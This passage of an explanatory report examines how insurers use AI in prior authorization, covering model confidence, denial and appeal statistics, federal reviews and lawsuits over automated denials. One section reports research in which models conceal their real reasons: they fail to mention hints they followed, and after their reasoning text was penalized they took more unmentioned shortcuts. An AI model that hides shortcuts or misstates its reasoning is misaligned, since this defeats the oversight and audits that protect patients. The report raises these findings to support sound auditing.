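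GPT-5's confidence scores, however, were more useful than its choices. When the correct answer was missing, its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence in only 19% of cases. A rule that escalated every answer with confidence of 80% or less would have caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers GPT-5 gave. But the rule would also have escalated many questions that GPT-5 could answer correctly, because its average confidence on normal questions was only about 81%.

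The test is somewhat artificial because it included all the clinical facts and only the list of answers was incomplete. An insurer would need to repeat it using real requests with a decisive page removed.

The probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word may be a better measure of confidence than the number it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did. The models in that study are old, and vendors do not always release the probabilities. Tahermazandarani and colleagues, for example, could not get them for GPT-5.

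### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An insurer can log that text, but it may leave out what led to the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects its actual reasoning by planting a hint, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment with six kinds of hints in which models disclosed using them well under 20% of the time. An insurer's file could contain a similar hint, such as a nurse's comment that the request "probably doesn't qualify". The model might follow the comment but cite only a missing therapy record in its explanation.

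*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Adding up weeks of treatment from nine separate visit notes may be such a task. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so length and detail are poor signs that the reasoning is faithful.

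Training can make a model more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone might have looked like success. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

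Suppose an auditor finds that an insurer's model sometimes writes "this scan is expensive" before recommending a denial. If the vendor then trains the model not to write such sentences, the next audit may find none, even though cost still affects the recommendations. The insurer should keep the model's written reasoning, because an improper reason that appears there deserves investigation. But it should not treat the absence of improper reasons as evidence that the decision was proper, and its contract should require the vendor to disclose any training that penalized the reasoning text.

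Reasoning can also mislead by omission, even if everything in it is true. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which a model's reasoning left out important parts of its decision. The researchers found them by changing the input and watching what the model did, which does not rely on the model's own explanation.

### Changing one fact at a time

An insurer can use the same method to test a stated reason. If the software recommends against an MRI because the record shows no physical therapy, a tester adds a valid therapy record and runs the request again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The tester can also change something that should make no difference, such as the patient's name or the price of the scan.

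Tests like these have found problems in medical AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added short demographic descriptions to 150 exam questions and gave the questions to six models. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of emergency triage in which switching the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. It also cites a study in which homelessness and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority but race did not.

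Anterior could use this approach on the question its own study left open. Few of the study's files mentioned race, but Anterior could add a racial description to thousands of them, run several versions of each file and count how often the recommendation changed. This would not capture every way race can matter, because doctors may write shorter or less sympathetic notes about some patients, and changing the racial description would not reproduce that.

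Because language models can be inconsistent, the tester has to run each version of the file many times. If the software approves the original in 5 of 50 runs and the changed version in 45 of 50, the change clearly affected the decision, but a rise from 5 to 8 could easily be chance.

Asking a model what would change its decision is a poor substitute for testing it with a changed request. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make a small, plausible clinical change to each question so that a different answer would be correct, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. If an insurer promises in a denial letter to approve the request once the patient sends a particular document, it should therefore base that promise on the written criteria and check it by rerunning the request with the document added.

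Insurers can also limit how much of the decision depends on a language model. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) combined a tool that finds the relevant policy text with explicit rules that a person can inspect. They report a 4.5% improvement in F1, a score that balances missed items against false alarms, and a 44% cut in the cost of running the model. One author works at Optum, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare, so this too is partly an industry result.

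If explicit rules determine the final recommendation, nobody has to trust the model's account of its reasoning. But if a language model extracts the facts from the medical record, the rules will apply the criteria to any facts the model gets wrong.

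## Denial rates, appeals and re-examined files

Tests of AI systems measure how software handles files that researchers chose, while insurers' statistics cover tens of millions of real requests. These statistics show how many requests insurers deny and how many denials are upheld on appeal. They show much less about how many denials were wrong, and almost nothing about the role software played.

### Denials and appeals by type of coverage

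Medicare Advantage has the best data because its insurers have reported to CMS for years. In 2024 they decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed.

CMS's interoperability rule required insurers in several programs to post denial and appeal percentages on their websites, with the first figures due by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiled the 2025 figures from the largest insurers. *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), used earlier Medicaid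 data from seven large companies.

| Coverage | Year | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers | 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, seven companies | 2019 | 12.5% | 11% | 36% |
| Medicaid managed care, eight large insurers | 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
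| HealthCare.gov plans, eight large insurers | 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare, a few services | 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The rise in Medicare Advantage from 7.7% to 12% does not show a trend, because the 2025 figures cover only standard (non-urgent) requests, leave out prescription drugs, and are averaged differently. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives one request per member and denies 12.8%, UnitedHealth Group's rate in 2024. The other receives three per member and denies 4.2%, Elevance's rate that year. Together they deny about 6.4% of all requests, but the membership-weighted average of their rates is 8.5%. KFF had little choice but to weight the 2025 figures by membership, because insurers did not have to publish how many requests they received.

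The same example shows why a denial rate is a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth issued about 12.8 denials per 100 members and Elevance about 12.6, so their members faced denials about equally often. Centene denied 12.3% of requests, a slightly lower rate than UnitedHealth's, but it received 2.9 requests per member, so it issued about 36 denials per 100 members.

An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring authorization for services it nearly always approves, which takes little work when software approves a request in seconds. Exempting doctors with good approval records raises the rate, because it removes easy approvals from the count.

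Marketplace insurers also report on claims, which are bills for care already given. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that these insurers denied 19% of in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers upheld about two-thirds of those appealed. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 36% were "other", so readers can infer little from the 19% rate about the decisions that clinicians review.

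Private employers' self-funded plans publish no prior authorization data. The required 2025 figures don't separate requests handled by software from those handled by people.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Doctors are more likely to appeal a denial when they are sure of the case and have the missing document at hand. The Medicare Advantage figures therefore don't show that four out of five of all denials are wrong.

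A reversal may also rest on new evidence. If the doctor's office first sends a therapy note with the appeal, the original reviewer may have been right to deny the request based on the file at the time. KFF makes this point about the overturn figures, which don't show how often this happens. An insurer can also code a reversal as "new information" even when the note was in its file from the start, as happened to the man with back pain.

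Insurers may have their own reasons to reverse a denial on appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that losing at this stage counts against the plan's star rating, its public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to reverse the few denials that are appealed. HHS OIG offers a more charitable explanation, that the prospect of outside review makes plans consider appeals more carefully. In 2019, Medicare Advantage plans overturned 82% of appealed denials, while Medicaid plans, which face no automatic outside review, overturned 36%.

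A low overturn rate doesn't prove that decisions are good either. In the 14 states that offered Medicaid patients an outside medical review, reviewers overturned 46% of the denials they saw, all of which the plans had already upheld. Only 5% of upheld denials reached outside review, so they were probably among patients' strongest cases. In Medicare Advantage, where every upheld denial goes to the independent reviewer, the reviewer overturned 9%.

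Fear of the outside reviewer can't explain everything. In June 2026, HHS OIG published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay: *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Both cover the decisions 19 insurers made in June 2024.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned |
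|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The overturn rates differ widely among the three types of care, even though the program and its rules on outside review were the same for all three. Insurers may fight harder over more expensive care, since traditional Medicare pays an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital and $16,000 for one in a nursing facility. Or the initial reviews of nursing-facility requests may have been worse. HHS OIG leans toward the second explanation and wants CMS to address "any breakdowns in the initial reviews".

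Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. At that rate, nearly every patient who appeals is approved. Whatever the insurer intended, coverage after a denial therefore depends on whether the patient has the energy to appeal while in the hospital.

One contractor, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, processed half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures are a good reason to examine its files, but they don't show whether software, training or a different mix of patients caused the higher denial rate.

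### From 9% to 98%

Appeal statistics do put some limits on the share of denials that are wrong, if one accepts what the appeals decided. Out of 100 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients or doctors appealed 11.5. Insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9.3, and upheld the other 2.2. Nobody tested the remaining 88.5. If *u* is the share of those untested denials that were wrong, then

wrong denials per 100 = 9.3 + 88.5*u*

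The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every untested denial was correct (*u* = 0), to about 98%, if every one was wrong (*u* = 1). An insurer and a patient advocate could therefore hold opposite views of the system that are both consistent with the data.

This range is too narrow unless every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was correct. The true figure could be below 9% if some reversals were based on new documents, or above 98% if insurers upheld some incorrect denials.

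People who don't appeal don't necessarily have weak cases, either. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, followed 234 million bills from 2019 through denial and resubmission. Insurers eventually paid between 46% and 73% of the spending they first denied, depending on the type of insurance and service. Only about 9% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials end in a reversal on appeal.

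The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Weinreb and Landon count any resubmission as an appeal, including one that may only fix a typing error. The appeal figures would also miss a corrected prior authorization request that a doctor sends without appealing. But some of the difference may be real, because a hospital that has already done the work has a billing office to pursue the payment it is owed, while a patient who is refused a scan may just go without it.

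Providers also differ in their capacity to contest denials. Doctors who treated the largest share of patients covered by both Medicare and Medicaid recovered 46% of their denied spending, compared with 51% for other doctors. Hospitals serving many low-income patients likewise recovered less than other hospitals for inpatient care, though more for outpatient care. An insurer that checked only appealed denials for mistakes might therefore miss more of them at clinics with small billing offices.

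### The Inspector General's review of denied files

Different reviewers can resolve this uncertainty by re-deciding a random sample of denials, whether or not they were appealed. HHS OIG did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for those services.

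The investigators listed every denial issued from June 1 to 7, 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers, which together covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. They drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, and dropped 70 ineligible cases. Coding experts checked each file against the rule the insurer had cited. If medical need was in dispute, a physician read the records. If that physician thought the service was necessary or was unsure, a panel of three had to reach a consensus.

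One of the two common causes was that insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another required an X-ray before a CT scan, although Medicare's policy on CT scans has no such general rule.

In other cases, the insurer asked for documents it didn't need and denied the request when they didn't arrive. Sometimes the documents were already in the file, as was the therapy note for the man with back pain.

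Payment denials had a higher error rate, 18%. Most of those errors came from people overlooking something, such as a document, or from incorrectly programmed or updated systems. Manual review is therefore not an error-free standard for judging software.

The 13% figure comes from a small sample. According to ThinkAdvisor (2022), the reviewers faulted 33 of 247 prior authorization denials. If this had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. The reviewers saw only the records that insurers supplied, and they presumably knew what the insurer had decided, since every file in the sample was a denial. The procedure also tended to favor the insurers, because one physician could agree with a denial but it took a panel of three to fault it on medical grounds.

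The larger problem is that it is unclear which denials were improper. CMS officials told HHS OIG that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's rules. HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would have objected to some of the denials that HHS OIG had faulted. The 13% figure is therefore the share of denied requests that met Medicare's rules, which may be higher than the share of denials that broke the law.

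The trade group AHIP said the findings gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If 5% of requests are denied and 13% of those denials are wrong, about one request in 150 is wrongly denied, which supports AHIP's point about scale. But the review projected about 85,000 such denials a year at the 15 insurers, and safeguards on denials exist to protect those patients.

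The 13% also helps to narrow the 9% to 98% range, at least for 2019. That year patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won 82% of the appeals, so insurers reversed about 6 in every 100 denials. If all six were real errors, the other seven of the 13 were among the 94 denials that stood. If none of the six met Medicare's rules on the original file, all 13 were among the 94. Very roughly, 7% to 14% of the denials that stood should have been approvals. That is still a lot of patients, though far fewer than if the 82% overturn rate applied to every denial.

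This may have changed since 2024, when CMS began requiring Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's criteria and limited when they may use their own. That should have reduced the most common cause of unjustified denials. But the overall denial rate rose that year, from 6.4% to 7.7%. Only re-examining the files would show whether the extra denials were justified.

The June 2026 reports don't give a rate of inappropriate denials, because they analyze denial and appeal figures instead of re-examining medical records. CMS reviews a sample of denials in its yearly audits of Medicare Advantage insurers, but HHS OIG noted in 2022 that CMS did not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from them. If CMS drew those samples at random and published the result, it would provide a yearly version of the 13% figure at little extra cost. In Medicaid, only 13 of the 37 states that HHS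 OIG surveyed regularly checked whether a sample of denials was appropriate. HHS OIG recommended in 2023 that CMS require these checks in every state, and CMS did not say whether it agreed.

### AI tools for writing appeals

If so many appeals succeed and so few people file them, a tool that makes appealing easier could matter more than any change in the first review. KFF says AI could help with appeals but gives no figures on the results. The published statistics are little use here because they don't show who or what wrote an appeal.

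Appeal rates for Medicare Advantage denials did not surge in the early years of chatbots. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but a jump in appeals in 2025 would not appear in the new figures on insurers' websites, because insurers had to publish only the percentage of appeals that succeeded. A rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

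Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the overturn rate barely moved, from 82% to 80.7%. Reversals rose from about 6.2 to 9.3 per 100 denials, so four more appeals per 100 denials led to roughly three more reversals. If people had already been appealing nearly all the winnable cases, the overturn rate should have dropped further. This suggests that more appeals may lead to more reversals, though the evidence is limited because the mix of services and insurers changed over those years.

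The overturn rate would drop at some point as appeals increased, even if more denials were reversed. Suppose AI doubled the appeal rate to 23%, and the new appeals succeeded only 40% of the time. The overturn rate would fall from 81% to 60%, but reversals would rise from 9.3 to 13.9 per 100 denials. An insurer could present the lower overturn rate as proof that its decisions had improved.

Cost is a large part of how doctors and hospitals decide whether to appeal. Weinreb and Landon cite an earlier study in which appealing cost roughly half as much as the revenue at stake. Software that writes the appeal letter would reduce that cost, but somebody still has to find the therapy record.

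### The missing comparison

These figures don't show whether automation makes denials more or less accurate. MACPAC, citing Mello and colleagues, reported in June 2026 that no study had compared denials or wrongful denials with and without automation. Its closest evidence is a Senate investigation, which found that one insurer's denials of care after hospital stays rose while it was automating reviews. The timing suggests that automation contributed, but new criteria, a new contractor or weaker requests could also explain the rise.

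A study comparing decisions with and without automation should report wrongful denials per 1,000 requests, because the share of denials that are wrong can fall even as the number of wrongful denials rises. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests. Without automation it denies 800, and 104 of those denials (13%) are wrong. With automation it denies 1,200, and 120 of them (10%) are wrong, so 16 more patients are wrongly refused care. The study should also report wrongful approvals, because software that approved every request would have no wrongful denials.

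A good audit trail would supply most of the data if it covered approved requests too. Researchers would also need the service, the patient's plan and the reviewing company for each request, and the original files for a random sample. Doctors would decide the sampled cases again without knowing the original outcome or whether software had been involved. The sample would include approvals so that the doctors couldn't assume every file was a denial.

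The doctors would need to review about 1,800 denials from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 13% to 10% of denials. Each group would be seven times as large as HHS OIG's sample of prior authorization files. Ideally, the insurer would randomly choose which requests its software may handle. If it refused, researchers could compare the regions or services that have the software with those that don't yet, since companies often introduce software in one region or for one service at a time.

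Researchers can also estimate the effect of state laws on automated denials by comparing plans within the same insurer, because ERISA exempts self-funded plans from these laws. For example, if wrongful denials fell from 13% to 9% of denials in covered plans after a law took effect, and from 13% to 11% in self-funded plans, the law would account for about two percentage points of the four-point drop. However, if the insurer adopted the new procedure for all its plans, both groups would improve together, and the comparison would show little or no effect even if the law had worked.

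Regulators are starting to collect some of the necessary data. CMS is running a voluntary pilot in which Medicare Advantage insurers report by type of service, and it plans to make this mandatory from 2027, though KFF expects the results to take several years. Since July 2026, states have had to report how many prior authorization requests their Medicaid plans receive. In 2025 Massachusetts ordered insurers to submit detailed counts by service, and it used them to prohibit prior authorization for a range of treatments.

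HHS OIG wants CMS to regularly collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject this. The data would let researchers compare naviHealth with other reviewers for similar patients, but it would not identify the software. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would come closer by making Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Those would only be totals, so someone would still have to review the files to find out which denials were wrong.

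## Investigations and lawsuits

Investigators and courts can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so their records can show details of how an insurer reached its decisions that denial and appeal statistics don't. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement usually leaves them unresolved. A court's findings are more reliable because both sides had a chance to contest the evidence.

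| Case | What the dispute is about | Safeguard said to be missing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho Medicaid | Budgets for care at home | Reasons for a cut; a reliable formula | Court ruled against the state in 2016 |
| Arkansas Medicaid | Hours of care at home | Reasons for a cut; public notice of the new system | Courts ruled against the state, 2016–2018 |
| UMR | Emergency visits and drug screens | Review of each claim; specific reasons | Settled in 2025 without an admission |
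| Cigna's PxDx | Bills for low-cost tests | A doctor's review of each claim | No ruling yet on a class action |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Nursing-home stays | A physician's own decision | Still gathering evidence in September 2026 |

### Unexplained cuts in Idaho and Arkansas

The two oldest cases concern Medicaid programs that pay for people with disabilities to get help at home. Both programs used a formula to decide how much help each person received.

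Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities individual budgets, and in 2011 many of those budgets fell. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued. Richard Eppink of the ACLU later recalled that the state at first called its budget formula a trade secret. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. Eppink said the state had built the formula from past records after discarding about two-thirds of them as incomplete or implausible.

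In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts, because the state's notices did not adequately explain them. The following year the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it produced arbitrary budgets, which violated the constitutional right to due process. That right requires a government to treat people fairly before it takes away a benefit.

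A clearer letter would have helped people contest errors about their own needs, but it would not have revealed the discarded records. To find those, someone had to examine how the state built the formula.

Until 2016, Arkansas let nurses use their judgment in setting hours of home care. It then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawsuits revealed that the vendor's software had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly and failed to account properly for diabetes. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

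A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate in 2016. In 2018 a state judge struck down the new system because the agency had adopted it without proper public notice.

The cerebral palsy error was in the vendor's code, so a panel of doctors could have approved the written method and still missed it. A record of how the software had used each diagnosis might have exposed the error in a single case, because Dobbs or her lawyer could have seen that her main condition had not been counted correctly.

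These rulings don't transfer easily to private insurers, because due process limits what governments can do. A worker in a self-funded plan has to rely on ERISA and the plan's own terms.

### UMR's diagnosis lists

UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, runs self-funded health plans for employers. In July 2023 the US Department of Labor sued it over two kinds of claims, both for care that patients had already received.

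The first concerned emergency room visits. For about 371 of its at least 2,136 plans, UMR compared the hospital's diagnosis codes with a list of conditions it counted as emergencies. It generally paid if at least one code was on the list. The department alleged that it otherwise denied the claim without looking at anything else. The employers, who funded the claims, never saw the lists.

The plans had promised a different test, the prudent layperson standard. It depends on whether a person with average medical knowledge could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate care. Severe chest pain could meet that standard even if the final diagnosis was acid reflux.

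According to the department, the denial notices were misleading as well as vague. One version read, "The plan excludes benefits for this treatment," although none of the plans excluded emergency care. Patients who believed this would have had no reason to appeal by describing their symptoms, the evidence most likely to help them. UMR also accepted informal appeals by phone but did not tell patients about them.

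The second kind of claim was for urine drug screens, which the plans covered if they were medically necessary. The department alleged that UMR applied no such test and changed its practice in two steps:

| Period | What UMR denied | What the notice told the patient |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 to August 25, 2018 | Every drug screen | Code 914: not considered medically necessary |
| August 26, 2018 to October 11, 2019 | Every screen from outside emergency rooms and urgent care centers | Code 914 |
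| After October 11, 2019 | The same | Code 515: more information needed from the provider |

According to the complaint, UMR made the August 2018 change because it had found that 98% of emergency-room screening denials were overturned on appeal. The usual caution about overturn rates matters less here. If the department is right, UMR had not judged the medical need for any of these tests, so any correct denials were correct only by chance.

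UMR's appeal results worked as a pattern trigger, but only after three years. The complaint gives no overturn rate for the other drug screens, which UMR allegedly kept denying.

According to the department, UMR still initially denied every non-emergency screen after it switched from code 914 to code 515. The new notice told patients to follow up with their provider, which would have been an improvement if UMR had genuinely been requesting records. Instead, the new code made a medical-necessity denial look like a paperwork problem. A regulator who counted only medical-necessity denials would have seen them fall sharply in October 2019, even if patients were no better off.

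### What the UMR settlement required

UMR asked the court to dismiss the case and then settled. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2025), filed in February, is neither an admission nor a denial of wrongdoing. UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million.

Patients were to receive $68.85 for each covered drug screen, or up to $172.12 if they proved they had paid more. If a patient's employer was still a client, UMR had 210 days to reprocess the emergency claims and pay the hospitals or doctors. Patients whose employers had left UMR could recover up to $353.22 per emergency claim, but they had to apply within 165 days and prove what they had paid, which could be difficult because the hospital bill might be years old.

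The order lets UMR charge most of this money to the employers' plans. That is defensible, because the plans would have owed the money if UMR had approved the claims. But UMR itself pays mainly the administrative costs and a penalty equal to 10% of the drug-screen payments. Even if those payments made up the entire $20.25 million minimum, the penalty would be only about $2 million.

UMR also said it no longer used either practice and promised 60 days' notice before resuming either if the law changed to allow it. The department can inspect up to 300 of the corrected notices that patients receive for reprocessed emergency claims. This is a useful check on the corrections, but it doesn't cover the notices UMR sends for new denials.

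### 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

In the UMR case, the department alleged that nobody looked at a claim before UMR first denied it. At Cigna, doctors signed the denials, and the dispute is over whether they reviewed the claims at all.

ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the test. If it wasn't, a doctor could deny the claim in a batch with others without opening the patient's file.

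At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but even if they had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 of the claims, or 0.4%.

Cigna said the reporting mischaracterized a simple tool. It said PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster, and does not use AI. Cigna also said the check does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. That timing fairly distinguishes PxDx from prior authorization, but a patient may still have to pay for the procedure.

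Whether 1.2 seconds is too short depends on what the doctor had to decide. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the mismatch is enough to deny the claim, and a doctor's review adds nothing. If the plan covers the test whenever the patient needs it, somebody has to consider the patient, and a doctor who signs denials in a batch is recording reviews that did not happen. An audit trail limited to the doctor's name, license and date would make all 300,000 denials look properly reviewed.

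Patients have sued Cigna in federal court in California. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that their complaint alleges denials at a rate of about one a second.

The court has not yet decided whether the patients may sue as a class, meaning on behalf of everyone in the same position. A *Minute Order* (2026) from Judge Dale Drozd's court gave them until October 15 to ask for permission. Cigna's response is due on December 23, and the patients' reply on February 24, 2027. A decision is therefore unlikely before the spring.

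### nH Predict and the nursing-home stay

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into a nursing facility for rehabilitation. As Potter summarizes the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of this care before an algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was done. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota.

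UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken had fractures, that appeals were made on his behalf and that his later care was not covered, but it denies any liability.

The algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones, according to Potter. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the algorithm is used. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the estimates to plan the patient's discharge. They can approve further care but not deny it. If they can't establish that it is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records individually.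 UnitedHealth says these physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

This is the approve-or-refer design again, with a difference in timing. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although the final schedule depends on their clinical judgment. The software can therefore affect a denial that it did not recommend. If it predicts a 17-day stay, the coordinator may schedule a review for day 16 and refer the case to a physician. If it had predicted 25 days, the same patient might have had another week of care before anyone questioned the need for it. The physician could truthfully say that the prediction played no part in the decision.

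In early 2026 naviHealth had about 1,960 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, or about 16 coordinators for each physician. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a physician working seven hours would have about 26 minutes per case. If each referred four, the physician would have less than seven minutes per case. UnitedHealth's description does not give the number of referrals, so the actual time per case could be longer or shorter.

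The most direct evidence of pressure on staff is reporting by STAT, cited by Potter, that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. If so, a coordinator who let one patient stay four extra days would need others to leave a total of four days early. Such a target would make it hard to treat the prediction as only planning information.

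Lokken's case also shows how late a full explanation can arrive. UnitedHealth notes that a patient whose coverage is ending gets a standard notice whose content CMS regulates. The patient receives the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage only after appealing. Patients, who may be in a nursing home at the time, therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they see the detailed reasons.

### The Senate's figures and the "90% error rate"

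*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization requests for care after hospital stays rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The judge handling the evidence in the Lokken case cited the report as showing that denials had more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

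The increase is only weak evidence about nH Predict. The Senate's percentages cover requests made before care begins, whereas Lokken lost coverage partway through a stay. The percentages also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool. Insurers relaxed some prior authorization rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low. The change of contractor could also have raised denials even without the algorithm.

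The best-known number in the case, a "90% error rate", is much less reliable. Potter explains that it is an overturn rate, the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would leave nearly all denials untested.

The 0.2% figure is doubtful. The federal inspectors who examined nursing-facility requests in June 2024 found that patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials. That sample covered a different period and only initial requests, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a 90-fold gap in appeal rates.

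### A promise in the plan documents

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law preempts them. Two related claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

The claims survived because the plan documents promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about members' care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether Medicare should have covered a particular stay. Tunheim later confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of the plan documents.

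The case may therefore establish whether physicians or nH Predict made the decisions, but it is not about whether the decisions were medically right. UnitedHealth could win if its physicians made the decisions themselves, even if they wrongly cut off thousands of patients, and it could lose if nH Predict made them, even if most were correct.

A promise in a contract is also weak protection, because the insurer can remove it from next year's documents. CMS's rule that a health professional must review medical-necessity denials would still apply, but Tunheim's ruling suggests that patients would have trouble enforcing that rule in court themselves.

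### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which internal records the patients could see. UnitedHealth had already produced more than 5,500 documents, but it argued that much of the rest was irrelevant to a contract claim. The *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) granted at least part of what the patients wanted in all seven categories.

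| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Development of nH Predict | Records of its design, goals, expected benefits, approval and use; the names of those involved | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Nursing-facility reviews | Policies and training since 2017; documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict | Policies for facilities that don't use the tool |
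| Purchase of naviHealth | Records on using it to handle claims for care after hospital stays, and on projected savings | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used on these claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors | The same records for other naviHealth employees |
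| AI Review Board | Its records on nH Predict and the names of its members | – |
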